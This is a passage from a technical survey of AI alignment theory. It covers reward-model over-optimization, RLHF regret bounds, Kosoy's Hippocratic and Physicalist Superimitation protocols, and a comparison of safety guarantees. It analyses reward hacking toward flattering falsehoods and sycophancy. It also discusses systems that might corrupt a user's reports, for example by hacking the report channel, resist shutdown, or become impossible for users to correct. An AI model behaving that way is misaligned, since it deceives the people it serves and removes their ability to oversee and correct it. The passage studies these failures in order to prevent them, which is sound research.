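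Suppose a chatbot answers a question well 99.9% of the time and gives a flattering falsehood the other 0.1%. The good answer has a true reward of 0.99 and the falsehood has a true reward of 0. A reward model scores the good answer correctly but gives the falsehood a 1. Its average error on the chatbot's answers is 0.1% of 1, or 0.001. A policy that maximizes the reward model's score always gives the falsehood, so its true reward is 0 and its regret is 0.99.

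In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently small average error in the reward model guarantees low regret if the data include every action in every situation with some probability. But they also prove that for any fixed average error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model achieves that error and still leads to high regret.

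For a single choice, both results follow from simple arithmetic. Let d be the rarest action's share of the data, and let ε be the average error. The error on any one action is at most ε/d. The learned model can overrate the action it recommends and underrate the best one, so regret is at most 2ε/d. In the chatbot example this bound is 2, which is too large to guarantee anything. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.00005, a twentieth of its current value. Better data collection can only help so much. If there are 10,000 different bad answers, at least one of them makes up no more than a ten-thousandth of any dataset, and a language model can produce far more bad answers than that.

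### What a penalty for leaving the base model achieves

With the usual KL penalty and exact optimization, training multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by e^(βr), where r is the learned reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The parameter β measures how hard the training optimizes, and a stronger penalty lowers it.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues show that similar mismatches persist under such penalties. In the chatbot example, the reward model scores the falsehood only 0.01 higher than good answers, so falsehoods become the majority only when β exceeds about 690, and the penalty works well. It works less well if good answers have a reward of 0.5, because the reward model then scores the falsehood 0.5 higher, even though the average error is still 0.001.

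| β | Share of falsehoods |
|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 0.1% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 14 | 52% |
| 20 | 96% |

One reason a KL penalty can fail to stop over-optimization is that a policy that always gives a particular falsehood, making it 1,000 times as likely as under the reference policy, has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats. Its chi-squared divergence is 999. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that KL penalties are not enough to stop this kind of over-optimization and proposes adding a chi-squared penalty.

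Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a bound that separates the two causes of the problem. Let h be the true reward, r the learned one and ρ the distribution of the answers on which people checked r. If both the trained policy and the ideal one pay the KL penalty, then

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot C\cdot \mathrm{Var}_\rho(h-r).$$

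The variance measures the reward model's error on the checked answers. The *coverage factor* C is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under a trained policy to its probability under ρ, where the trained policies are all those that training would produce for a reward between r and h. In the last row of the table, the variance is 0.001, but C is about 957 because training raises the falsehood's probability from 0.1% to 96%. The bound is therefore 9.6, compared with an actual regret of 0.80. With the same variance on data with a coverage factor of 2, the bound would be 0.02. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that no method can avoid the effect of poor coverage in the worst case.

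### Choosing which answers people check

The bound suggests that people should check answers the system might give after training, even if it rarely gives them now. Dandapanthula and colleagues start from the policy that training on the uncorrected reward model would produce. For each answer, they find the highest probability it could have under any plausible correction of the reward model, and they pick answers for checking in proportion to that probability. They call this *envelope sampling* and prove that it gives the lowest possible worst-case coverage factor.

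In a stylized version of the chatbot problem, 100 different falsehoods together make up 0.1% of the base policy's answers, and each check corrects the reward model on only one answer. About 1,500 envelope samples are enough to find all the falsehoods with 95% probability. After 71,000 samples from the base policy, about half of the falsehoods would still not have been found on average.

An experiment with a real language model gave similar results. The model answered trivia questions after a user had expressed belief in a wrong answer, and the same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user, judged the answers. Before any optimization, the model answered 3.1% of the questions wrong. Optimizing for the judge's score at a β of 4 raised this to 37.7%. Checking 256 answers from the base policy left the error rate above 33%, whereas checking 256 envelope samples reduced it to 2.1%. The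 experiment allowed only two answers per question and calculated the optimized policy exactly. In a less artificial test, models wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and eight checked notes were used to rewrite the judge's instructions. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the base policy, but fell to 1.0% when they were envelope samples. Another language model checked the notes, since a physician could not review thousands of them.

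The method must assume a limit on how wrong the original reward model can be, because that limit determines which corrections count as plausible. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption usually can't be verified. The method also can't address a falsehood that the base policy never produces, but training with a KL penalty can't produce that falsehood either.

### Regret when people compare answers

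People usually find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to give either one a score. Most theorems about learning from such comparisons use the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(a)-R(b))}}.$$

This is Boltzmann-rationality with two options and β = 1, so it makes the same normative assumption. It also makes large differences in reward hard to measure. When one answer is better by 10 units, raters choose the other only once in 22,000 comparisons, and a difference of 12 would produce much the same data. Some early regret bounds grew exponentially with the range of the rewards, and *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes later work that avoids this by measuring regret in preference probabilities.

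The best recent rates are for a system that repeatedly fits a reward function to all comparisons so far, optimizes it with a KL penalty, and collects new comparisons on the resulting policy's answers. Wu and colleagues showed earlier that the regret of the whole randomized policy grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) considers only the answer that the fitted reward ranks highest, and proves that its total regret stays below a constant, however long the system runs.

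The proof assumes that the class of reward functions being fitted contains the true one and is compact, which roughly means that a finite number of its members can approximate all the rest. It also assumes that under every reward function in the class, the best answer beats all others by some minimum margin. Any reward function that ranks a wrong answer highest then differs detectably from the true one, and the chance that it still fits the data best falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. If that chance were e^(−n/1000) after n comparisons, the expected number of wrong answers chosen over an infinite run would be about 1,000.

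This is consistent with the chatbot example. If two reward functions in the class differ only on an answer that appears 0.1% of the time, the system needs thousands of comparisons to tell them apart, and the constant is correspondingly large. Kang also counts only the regret of the top-ranked answer, not that of the randomized answers raters see while the system is learning.

All these results assume that raters' choices reflect the true reward. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, relax this. In each of K episodes, M raters compare the system's attempt at a task with an attempt by a fixed reference policy. An ideal rater would choose according to a known function of the difference in reward, such as Bradley-Terry. Each actual rater's probabilities may deviate from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω over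 all episodes. Shi and colleagues' algorithm gives less weight to episodes about which it is still uncertain, and its regret is at most about

$$\sqrt{K/M}+\omega,$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. With 10,000 episodes, four raters and an ω of 10, the formula gives 60. A standard algorithm that treats the raters as unbiased can have a regret of about ω√K, or 1,000.

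Extra raters reduce only the first term. If every rater overrates flattering attempts by five percentage points in each comparison, ω is 500 after 10,000 episodes and keeps growing in proportion to K. Regret per episode can then stay near 5% however many raters the developer hires. The developer cannot detect the bias from the comparisons, because unbiased raters who value flattery would produce the same ones.

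## A protocol that infers a user's goals and pursues them

To infer the preferences of the person it serves, the *user*, a system needs some source of information besides comparisons between answers. Kosoy has suggested two. In a 2021 proposal, the user repeatedly estimates their own chance of succeeding at a task, and the system uses these estimates in place of a reward. In a later and much more ambitious proposal, the system works out which computation in the universe is the user and what that computation is trying to achieve.

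### Doing no worse than the user alone

The 2021 proposal starts from what Kosoy calls the *Hippocratic principle*, which is that the system should not make things worse, according to the user's own beliefs, than if the user had carried on alone. The system and the user share one set of controls, such as a keyboard. At each step, the system either acts or lets the user act, as Kosoy's delegating agent does.

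Write υ for a possible universe, ζ for the system's prior over universes, and V_υ(T) for how good the situation is from the user's point of view when the task ends at T. The user's policy is π^u and the system's is π^a. For every way of choosing the end point T, the principle requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{\upsilon\sim\zeta}\Big[\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi^u}_{\upsilon}[V_\upsilon(T)]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi^a}_{\upsilon}[V_\upsilon(T)]\big)\Big]\le\epsilon.$$

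The difference inside the brackets is the system's regret relative to the user. Negative regret counts as zero, so a gain in one universe cannot offset a loss in another. Suppose the system improves the outcome by 0.5 in one of two equally likely universes and worsens it by 0.1 in the other. The average effect is a gain of 0.2, but the left-hand side is 0.05, which breaks the rule if ε is 0.01.

A system that always lets the user act meets the requirement but is useless. Kosoy sketched a more useful protocol called *Hippocratic timeline-driven learning*. The user keeps reporting a timeline, which gives the probability that they will have succeeded or failed by each future date if they continue working alone. The system learns to predict what the user would do next and what they would report afterwards. It then considers several short plans that the user might have followed anyway and carries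 out one that leads to a high reported chance of success. This is a form of *quantilization*, which means choosing at random from the better actions a person might take instead of searching for the best possible action.

Some plans would raise the report without raising the chance of success, such as getting the user drunk or hacking the channel that carries the report. Kosoy counts any such corruption as failing the task. If the user alone would cause corruption with probability δ, and the system picks from the best fraction φ of the user's plans, then the probability of corruption is at most δ/φ. For a user with a 1% chance of corruption in the next hour and a system that picks from the best fifth, the limit is 5%. If this user alone would have a 30% chance of eventually succeeding, a plan at the 5% limit needs about a 31.6% chance of success in the runs without corruption to match that,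 because 95% of 31.6% is 30%.

The timeline matters because people mostly want help with tasks they expect to fail at. This user expects a 70% chance of failure over the whole project, and the system can't rule out that all of it comes from corruption. Dividing 70% by a fifth gives a limit of 350%, which rules out nothing. But the user expects almost no failure within the next hour, so the system can safely plan for an hour, ask for a new timeline, and repeat. With the same hourly risk, it has to become more cautious once the user's chance of success passes 95%, because no plan could then improve that chance enough to make up for a 5% risk of corruption.

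The method relies heavily on the user's estimates. The user must not underestimate the chance of failing soon, including the chance of being manipulated without noticing. If the true hourly chance is 5% rather than 1%, the limit on corruption is 25%. An uncorrupted user must also be able to tell, after each short plan, whether their prospects have really improved. One commenter doubted this, citing chess, where people misjudge many of the best moves. Kosoy replied that such a system would play much better than its user but worse than an unconstrained one, and that this might be good enough.

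The Hippocratic principle is a definition, and Kosoy presents timeline-driven learning as evidence that a system could satisfy it, not as a finished design.

### The later protocol in outline

Kosoy's later proposal drops the restriction to plans that the user might have followed. Kosoy first called it PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", and then *Physicalist Superimitation*. A superimitator takes another agent's policy and pursues the same goals much more effectively. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* specifies the protocol as follows:

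1. For each hypothesis about the universe, find all the agents in it.
2. Identify which of them is the user. If there is no user, or more than one, discard the hypothesis.
3. Infer the user's *utility function*, which assigns a number to each way the world could go according to how much the user wants it.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility, using in each hypothesis the utility function of the user found there.

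If ζ(h) is the prior weight of hypothesis h and U_h is the utility function of the user in h, the last step chooses the policy π that maximizes

$$\sum_h \zeta(h)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{h}[U_h].$$

The protocol specifies what the system should achieve but does not give a procedure the system could run. Some of its parts are much more developed than others.

| Part | What Kosoy and colleagues have |
|---|---|
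| Telling which programs a universe runs | A definition, and theorems about its properties |
| Telling which programs are agents | A tentative definition with a few proven properties |
| Recovering an agent's utility function | A conjecture that is false as first stated |
| Identifying the user | An informal method |
| Showing that the system's beliefs match the user's | An informal conjecture |
| Showing that the system is aligned | An informal criterion and an outline of an argument |
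| Running the protocol | No known practical algorithm |

### Which programs the universe runs

To find the user in a hypothesis, the system needs hypotheses that describe the whole universe, but standard learning agents have hypotheses only about their own observations. A physical theory describes particles and fields, so to use one, such an agent has to add *bridge rules* that translate the state of the universe into its observations, such as the pixels of its camera. These rules can be more complicated than the laws of physics.

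They also lead to strange beliefs. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes an agent whose camera somebody covers with a towel. "All pixels are black" is a very simple event from the agent's point of view, so the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics, and the agent has to take it seriously. A physicist would reject it, because a towel over one particular camera is complicated to specify in a description of the universe.

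In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel avoid bridge rules by treating an agent as a program. A hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs, expressed as a generalized credal set. The *bridge transform* turns this into a belief about which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would have differed had the program's output differed.

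The simplest case has one program, which outputs 0 or 1. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if the output is 0. The lamp is on with probability at least 0.2 and off with probability at least 0.1 whatever the output, so the two distributions overlap by 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the universe does not run the program is at most this overlap. If the lamp were equally likely to be on in both cases, the overlap would be 1, and nothing would indicate that the program runs.

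An agent that knows its own source code can use the transform to look for places where the universe runs that code and see which inputs the code receives there. The agent should expect to observe those inputs. The towel is no longer a problem, because a hypothesis in which one camera's pixels change the laws of physics has to describe that camera.

The same operation can locate other programs, including the user. Finding the user's program would reveal what the user would have done in situations that never arose, which no amount of observation can do. It might also settle where the person ends and the surroundings begin, so a designer would not have to decide whether the user's actions are muscle movements, nerve signals or thoughts.

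Kosoy and Appel prove that the transform always exists and that it behaves consistently when a more detailed description of the universe replaces a coarser one. Their proofs cover finite sets of programs and physical states. They had not yet proved any regret bound for an agent that reasons this way.

### Which programs are agents

A universe runs countless programs, most of which have no goals, so the protocol needs a test that identifies agents and their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection applies here too, because a utility function that rewards doing exactly what the person does will always fit the person's behavior.

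Kosoy's answer is to subtract the length of the explanation from the difficulty of the achievement. Write K for the length of the shortest program that produces something. The *agency measure* of a policy π is

$$g(\pi)=\max_{U,\,\zeta}\Big(\min_{\pi'}K(\pi')-K(U,\zeta)\Big),$$

where U is a candidate utility function, ζ is a candidate prior that favours simple hypotheses, and π′ ranges over all policies that achieve at least as much expected utility as π. The first term is large if only long programs can do as well as the agent. The second is large if the goal and beliefs take many bits to describe.

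Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a strong chess player's exact policy takes 12,000 bits to write down, and that the shortest practical program that wins as often takes 10,000.

| Candidate goal | Bits to describe the goal and beliefs | Bits in the shortest program that does as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win | 500 | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| To lose | 500 | 200 | −300 |
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 0 |
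| To make exactly these moves | 12,000 | 12,000 | 0 |

The contrived goal in the last row fits the player perfectly, but its description has to contain the whole policy, so the two terms cancel and the score is about zero. The explanation that the player has no goal scores about zero too, because any program would do equally well. The measure also rejects the goal of losing, which simplicity alone cannot do. A strong player rarely loses, and almost any short program would lose more often.

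This answers the objection only by adding an assumption. The measure assumes that agents try to achieve their goals, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann allow for an agent that systematically does the opposite of what it wants. Few people would mind ruling out such an agent, but doing so requires a normative assumption of the kind they say every method needs. That assumption also affects the result in less obvious cases. If a person's habits make them do badly at something they care about, the measure gives less weight to that goal and more to whatever the habits happen to achieve.

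The example also counts only practical programs, but Kosoy's current definition has no such limit. Without one, a short program could win at chess by searching every possible game, and the player's score would fall sharply. Kosoy expects to replace the definition with one that accounts for computing time.

Some properties of the present version are easy to prove. A computable policy cannot score much higher than the length of its own description, so the score is roughly the number of bits in the policy that contribute to its agency. Changing the programming language used to measure length changes the score by at most a constant. The idealized agent AIXI has an infinite score, and computable policies can have arbitrarily high scores.

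None of this shows that the best-scoring utility function is the agent's real one. Kosoy conjectured that it would be nearly unique for a perfect agent. Under this conjecture, if one policy is AIXI's policy for two computable utility functions with the same prior, the two functions should be equivalent, up to a change of scale, among all futures that begin with the same long enough history. Kosoy later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. So no theorem supports the protocol's most important step, identifying the user's real goal. In the chess example, a second goal with a score of 9,480 might agree with "to win" in every game so far and differ in the next.

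Real people are far from perfect agents, and Kosoy suspects that this makes their utility functions somewhat ambiguous. A superimitator might recover a perfect agent's goal exactly, but it could not improve on what that agent already does. It could do better than an imperfect agent, but errors in the inferred goal could cancel the improvement. Kosoy proposes giving the system an advantage that does not depend on the user's mistakes, such as more observations or a faster computer. The system would then do what the user would do with the same resources.

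### Picking out the user

The system has to distinguish its user from every other agent in the universe, including other people, animals, other AI systems and perhaps aliens. Kosoy proposes choosing the agent with the closest causal connection to the system when it starts running. Suppose the system starts in a room where the user can read everything it prints and it can watch the user through a camera. Information then flows quickly in both directions between them, and no other agent exchanges information with the system as quickly.

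One version of the test measures how much information about an agent's action would reach another agent's later observations if the action were chosen at random. If the system prints eight random letters, which carry about 38 bits, the person at the screen sees all of them within a second. Someone who reads a summary a week later receives far fewer bits. In the other direction, the system receives only part of the information in the user's actions, because no camera captures every nerve signal in the user's body. The system would therefore allow only a short time for information to travel there and back, and select the agent that exchanges the most within that time. The room must not contain any agent besides the user and the system, and the threshold for agency has to be high enough to exclude a fly.

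The system considers only the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing them into someone easier to please. But if the user later sincerely changes their mind, the system may still pursue their old goals. The utility function might already allow for some changes of mind, because the user's program determines how they would respond to new experiences, but the specification doesn't guarantee this.

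The earlier version, PreDCA, searched for *precursors*, meaning agents that could have prevented the system from existing. It then classified them, perhaps using a rough model of the human brain. It discarded any hypothesis with a hostile precursor and combined the utility functions of the human precursors. Kosoy had no concrete plan for building the classifier. The later version needs only one user, and Kosoy leaves the extension to groups of users as an exercise for the reader.

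Even with one real user, different hypotheses can contain different candidates, and adding up the candidates' utilities is a crude way to combine them. Kosoy suggests a further round of *Nash bargaining*, which maximizes the product of the candidates' gains over what the original policy would give them. Suppose one plan gives two equally weighted candidates gains of 4 and 1, and another gives them 2.5 and 2. The first plan has the larger sum (5 compared with 4.5), but bargaining favours the second, more even plan because its product is larger (5 compared with 4).

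### By whose beliefs?

Kosoy defines alignment by what a rational user would choose. A system is approximately aligned if it approximately maximizes the user's expected utility, calculated using the user's own beliefs.

The criterion concerns the beliefs the system starts from, so the system can still come to have more accurate beliefs than the user by gathering evidence. Suppose a user thinks a bridge is probably safe, and the system has an inspector's report showing a crack. A system that started with the user's beliefs and updated them on the report would close the bridge, as the user would want. A system that started with very different beliefs might read the same report as a sign that someone is simulating the bridge, and do something the user would consider insane.

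The criterion therefore requires that the system have the right utility function and that its beliefs not lead it to hypotheses the user would reject. Kosoy argues that the second requirement deals with malign hypotheses.

### Simulation hypotheses

Kosoy is particularly concerned about one type of malign hypothesis, in which an intelligent agent in another universe tries to influence ours by simulating an AI system's surroundings, so that the system cannot distinguish the two universes. Kosoy and Appel point out that the simulator can also make its version simpler to describe. If pointing to the system's camera feed takes 1,000 bits in our universe and 900 in the simulator's, and the laws of both are equally simple, then a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit favours the simulation by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. The simulation matches reality until a moment the simulator chooses, then departs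 from it in a way that leads the system to take an irreversible action.

This can work even if no simulator exists, as long as the system works out that such simulators are plausible and what they would want. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* proposes the name *metacosmology* for the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life wants. In principle, this knowledge could help a designer build an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses, but Kosoy thinks this might be very difficult.

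Physicalist Superimitation relies instead on Kosoy's *Physicalist Agreement Conjecture*, which holds that two physicalist agents should come to hold similar beliefs if they live in the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. Agents that use bridge rules may not agree even if their priors look the same, because each agent's prior is about its own observations. For example, simulators have more reason to target a powerful AI system than its user, so the AI could become convinced that it is in a simulation while the user does not.

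Kosoy argues that this difference disappears for physicalist agents. The system watches the user closely, so a simulator trying to fool it must also simulate the user. A physicalist user expects to have the experiences of their own program wherever it runs, including inside such a simulation. The user and the system should therefore give the simulation about the same probability.

A simulator might try to save effort with a crude imitation of the user that fools the system but the real user wouldn't recognize as themselves. Kosoy answers that the imitation would have to be good enough that the system couldn't distinguish it from reality, and that the test for agents could, if necessary, accept crude copies. But a looser test might also accept agents that are not the user at all.

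The user's prior also has to be similar to the system's, which is hard to ensure because nobody knows what a person's prior is. Kosoy expects the two priors to differ in the way two programming languages do. With enough data the difference would stop mattering, but an agent can fall into a trap before it has enough. Kosoy also raised the possibility that agreement requires similar utility functions. That could make the argument circular, because the system is supposed to learn the user's utility function through the protocol that the argument is meant to prove safe.

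Even if the conjecture is true, the system and an ideal version of the user could both accept a false simulation hypothesis. Kosoy says that a shared mistake like this is not a failure of alignment, and that is correct by the stated criterion. But most people never consider such hypotheses when they make decisions. They might be horrified to learn that their assistant had taken an irreversible action because of one, even if reasoning fully from their own prior would have led them to the same action.

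### The monotonicity problem

The bridge transform can show that the universe runs a program, but in its original form it can never show that the universe doesn't, because a closer look at the physical world might always reveal some small process that depends on the program's output. Kosoy and Appel found that this limits what a physicalist agent can want. The universe running more programs can never increase the agent's loss, a restriction they call the *monotonicity principle*.

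For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then always the worst outcome, so the agent could not prefer death to a life of torture. Making another copy of itself would also never do harm. An agent that cares about others could not object to someone running a simulation of a suffering person. Most people have preferences that break the rule, so if the user has to be a physicalist agent of this type, the protocol cannot represent what they want.

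Kosoy and Appel thought the most likely explanation was that people are not perfect physicalists, because human evolution did not require them to be. They also considered that the theory might be wrong, that an agent can never be certain its death is the end, and that people should accept the odd consequences. Alternatively, the system could treat the user as a privileged observer with their own bridge rules and reason from the user's point of view. This would remove the restriction on the user's preferences. Simulation hypotheses would regain their advantage, but the user and the system would share those hypotheses.

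Kosoy has since proposed a modified theory without the monotonicity principle. It requires only that a program runs whenever its output determines whether some other program runs, and that if a program runs, so do all logically equivalent programs. It replaces the original transform with a more conservative one, which assumes that a program does not run unless the hypothesis gives a reason why it must. Kosoy shows how to construct hypotheses that meet these conditions, so the user's utility function could count some computations as bad.

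In a later review of the agenda, Kosoy called monotonicity by far the biggest problem with the framework and said the solution was potentially very important. The solution is described in a short technical note, and it leaves part of the problem unsolved. An agent can learn that a program is running but cannot confidently learn that it isn't. If the user mainly wants nobody to run a certain computation, the agent may never be sure that it has succeeded.

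### Do people have utility functions?

Many people object that humans have no utility function to infer, because they are inconsistent and impatient, and sometimes seem to consist of several selves with different aims. Kosoy replies that people often change their behaviour when someone points out that it is irrational, which suggests the irrationality was not part of what they wanted. It could come from limited time and information, or from random noise.

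Kosoy also argues that the objection undermines itself, because anyone who asks whether an AI system is good, safe or aligned already assumes that people have values for it to be aligned with. The idea of a person with definite values is an approximation, but so is the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers calculate even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. Multiple selves might cooperate well enough to behave like a single agent. If they don't, Kosoy would extend the theory, but only after researchers understand the simple version and can see that it fails.

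This is a good reason to try the approximation, but it doesn't show that the agency measure finds the right one. Astronomers who disagree about where the sun ends get nearly the same centre of mass, but two descriptions of a person's values could fit their life equally well and recommend very different futures, especially when a powerful system pursues each of them to the limit. The uniqueness conjecture was supposed to help settle whether the answer is as stable for people as it is for the sun, but it failed, and it covered only perfect agents.

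In a more developed version of Kosoy's theory, an agent has an internal computer on which it can run programs, and its policy includes what it chooses to compute. Kosoy suspects that parts of a person's inner life, such as deliberate reasoning, would count as inputs and outputs of this kind. The system would then have evidence beyond outward behaviour, and could distinguish someone who considered an option and rejected it from someone who never thought of it.

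### From a specification to a program

A system could not carry out the protocol literally, because it would have to go through every hypothesis about the universe, search each one for agents, and compute the lengths of shortest programs, which no algorithm can do in general. Kosoy hopes that an efficient algorithm could approximate the result without these steps, as some learning algorithms come close to the best average performance without tracking every hypothesis. The details are unknown, and Kosoy does not expect to begin describing them until the underlying theory is much further along.

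One critic objected that a practical algorithm might bring back the dangers that the specification leaves out. A system that has to invent new concepts may need to pursue understanding as a goal, which could give it reasons to gain resources or resist being turned off. This problem doesn't arise for a system that only updates the weights on a fixed list of hypotheses, because it has no aims of its own while it learns. Kosoy answered a similar worry by saying that the eventual algorithm must come with a proof, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that it converges to the right hypothesis. That would rule out the danger, but it makes the protocol's safety depend on a theorem about an algorithm nobody has designed.

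Kosoy has sketched what such a theorem might say. Traps prevent a physicalist agent from learning about the universe by trial and error, but such an agent can learn about mathematics by running programs. In the sketch, a learner first experiments on a computer without seeing the outside world, then writes a program for a separate controller that acts in the world. The learner's regret should go to zero as its computing time grows. The definition ignores side effects of running programs, although a program could in principle exploit a flaw in the hardware. Kosoy thinks an attack is unlikely during training because nothing inside the learner has information about the outside world.

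Once the system is confident that it has found the user and inferred their goals, it will defer to the user only as far as those goals require. If the inference is wrong, the user may be unable to correct it. Kosoy lists this among PreDCA's main weaknesses and suggests better tools for inspecting the system. Kosoy also suggests combining the protocol with the Hippocratic principle, which would stop the system from acting on a guess about the user's goals when the user could do better alone. The combined system would again depend on reliable information about the user's policy and preferences, such as the timelines.

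Kosoy nevertheless believes that it may be easier to align a full superintelligence with something like this protocol than to build a weaker system that stays safely within a narrow field. The plan is to develop the theory of agents first, then study a simplified formal model of the protocol, then gradually make the model's assumptions more realistic. In 2023 the protocol was still informal. The later review lists progress on regret bounds, efficient descriptions of complex environments and an interpretation of quantum mechanics in physicalist terms, but no formal model of the protocol. Kosoy wrote in the review that the agenda still had more open problems ready for work than researchers. In January 2026 Kosoy was recruiting again through a mentorship at PIBBSS, an AI safety research programme.

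## What the guarantees share and where they differ

Kosoy's protocol has the most ambitious goal of the seven attempts, and it is the only one with no theorem or experiment to support its central claim. The table compares all seven.

| Case | Promise | Compared with | Must be in the hypothesis class | Demand on the human | Defence against irreversible harm | Proved, tested or conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
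| Kosoy's delegating agent | Nearly all the obtainable reward, with rare queries | The best policy for the true environment | The true pair of environment and mentor, on a finite list | Never takes an unsafe action, sometimes takes the best one | Queries unless every hypothesis left on the list allows the action | Proved |
| Plaut and colleagues' agent | Nearly the mentor's reward and chance of survival, with rare queries | The mentor | The mentor's policy, in a class simple enough to learn | Acts by a fixed policy that carries over between similar situations | Queries in unfamiliar situations | Proved |
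| Cohen and colleagues' imitator | What the mentor would never do stays very unlikely | The mentor | The mentor's policy, on a countable list | Acts the same way whoever took the earlier actions | Queries when its leading models of the mentor disagree | Proved, with a small simulation |
| Infra-Bayesian learners in theory | At least the guaranteed reward, on average | The highest value that a true hypothesis guarantees | A credal set that contains the true distribution | Nothing | None: no lasting state, or regular resets | Proved |
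| Aryal and colleagues' coded agent | The best worst-case reward | The best worst-case policy | The true world, among a few scenarios | Nothing | None: a rare large loss stands in for a trap | Tested on small problems |
| Reward learning | Low regret if the learned reward is accurate where it matters | The best policy for the person's true reward | The true reward function | Chooses as the behaviour model assumes | None | Proved given the behaviour model, partly tested |
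| Physicalist Superimitation | The user's highest expected utility | What a rational user would choose | A universe with one identifiable user | Has goals definite enough to infer | A prior close to the user's | Conjectured |

### Where the knowledge of traps comes from

All three agents in the table that have a proven defence against traps also have a mentor. As the two-button problem showed, an agent can't always find out about traps safely by itself. Kosoy would rather involve a human than write down the necessary knowledge as a formal specification, because much of what people know is intuitive and hard to formalize.

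Other researchers have tried written specifications. Plaut and colleagues describe agents that know from the start exactly which actions cause a catastrophe, and others that know one fully safe policy and return to the beginning at regular intervals. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests starting with less knowledge. In its *expanding safety envelope* approach, the agent knows a few safe actions and uses them to discover more. For example, a robot that can safely drive along a corridor might look through the doorways and enter the rooms whose floors look sound. The guarantee would compare the robot with the best policy that uses only the safe actions it can discover this way, so missing a valuable room behind a closed door wouldn't count against it. But the robot still needs to know beforehand what a sound floor looks like.

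Plaut and colleagues also want agents to learn from mistakes that are bad but not fatal, the way people become more careful about food after serious food poisoning. This would reduce the need for a mentor, but it would still require outside knowledge, because the agent would have to assume that small harms are a guide to large ones. The two-button problem has no small harms to learn from.

### The price of a wider class

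The guarantees get weaker as the agent assumes less about its environment. Kosoy's delegating agent is guaranteed to approach the best possible reward, but only if the environment is on a finite list. Plaut and colleagues' agent and Cohen and colleagues' imitator need no such list, but they are guaranteed only to stay close to the mentor. An infra-Bayesian learner can leave most of the world unspecified, but it is then guaranteed only the worst-case value.

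A wider class of environments can still be learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory* gives a theorem that a countable class is learnable if every finite subset of it is. It also gives a rule of thumb that a class is learnable if no short-lived mistake does too much harm in any of its environments. But learnability puts no limit on how long learning takes. If the tenth environment on a list takes 2¹⁰ steps to learn, the hundredth takes 2¹⁰⁰, and so on, the whole list can be learnable even though no single horizon is long enough for all of it.

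### Three meanings of low regret

Regret measures how far an agent's earnings fall short of a reference, so regret figures from different papers mean little unless the reader knows which reference each one uses. Suppose the best policy for some environment would earn 100 units in a year, the mentor would earn 70, and the strongest true hypothesis guarantees 60. An agent with a regret of 5 earns 95 if the reference is the best policy, 65 if it is the mentor, and might earn only 55 if it is the guaranteed value. If the mentor earned 30 instead, matching the mentor would be the weakest of the three guarantees.

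The highest reference is not always the safest to aim for, because the 100 units depend on a reward function that somebody wrote down, perhaps with something important missing. Plaut and colleagues' final theorem holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, including the one the designer had in mind but couldn't write down. A designer who trusts the mentor more than the written reward function therefore has good reason to prefer this weaker guarantee.

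### The password game

Learning can also be hopelessly slow when nothing is irreversible. One might expect an agent to learn a simple environment quickly if it can easily get from any state to any other. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers regret bounds of roughly this form:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T\le C\,K^{a}D^{b}T^{c},\qquad c<1.$$

Here K is the number of bits in the shortest description of the environment, D is the diameter, and C, a, b and c are constants. The hope is reasonable because Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proved a similar result for bandits, where regret grows as the square root of the amount of information to be learned.

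The counterexample is Kosoy's password terminal. It has two keys, 0 and 1, and clears the screen after n keypresses unless they match the password. Once the terminal is unlocked, the agent receives 1 unit of reward per step for as long as it presses 0. Pressing 1 locks the terminal again.

With n = 40, the description consists of some short rules and 40 bits for the password. The diameter is only 79, because someone who knows the password but starts with one wrong digit on the screen needs 39 keypresses to clear it and 40 more to unlock the terminal. But there are 2⁴⁰ passwords, about 1.1 trillion, and each failed attempt rules out just one. The agent needs about 550 billion attempts on average, which would take roughly 700 years at 1,000 keypresses a second.

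Suppose the rules take 60 bits, so K is 100, and set C to 1 and each exponent to one half. The formula then allows a regret of about 89,000 after a million steps. In that time, the agent can make at most 25,000 attempts, which gives it a 1 in 44 million chance of finding the password. Someone who knew the password would have earned nearly a million units, so the agent's regret is nearly a million. Larger constants don't help, because K and D grow only in proportion to n, while the number of passwords doubles with every digit. With a long enough password, the regret exceeds any bound of this form.

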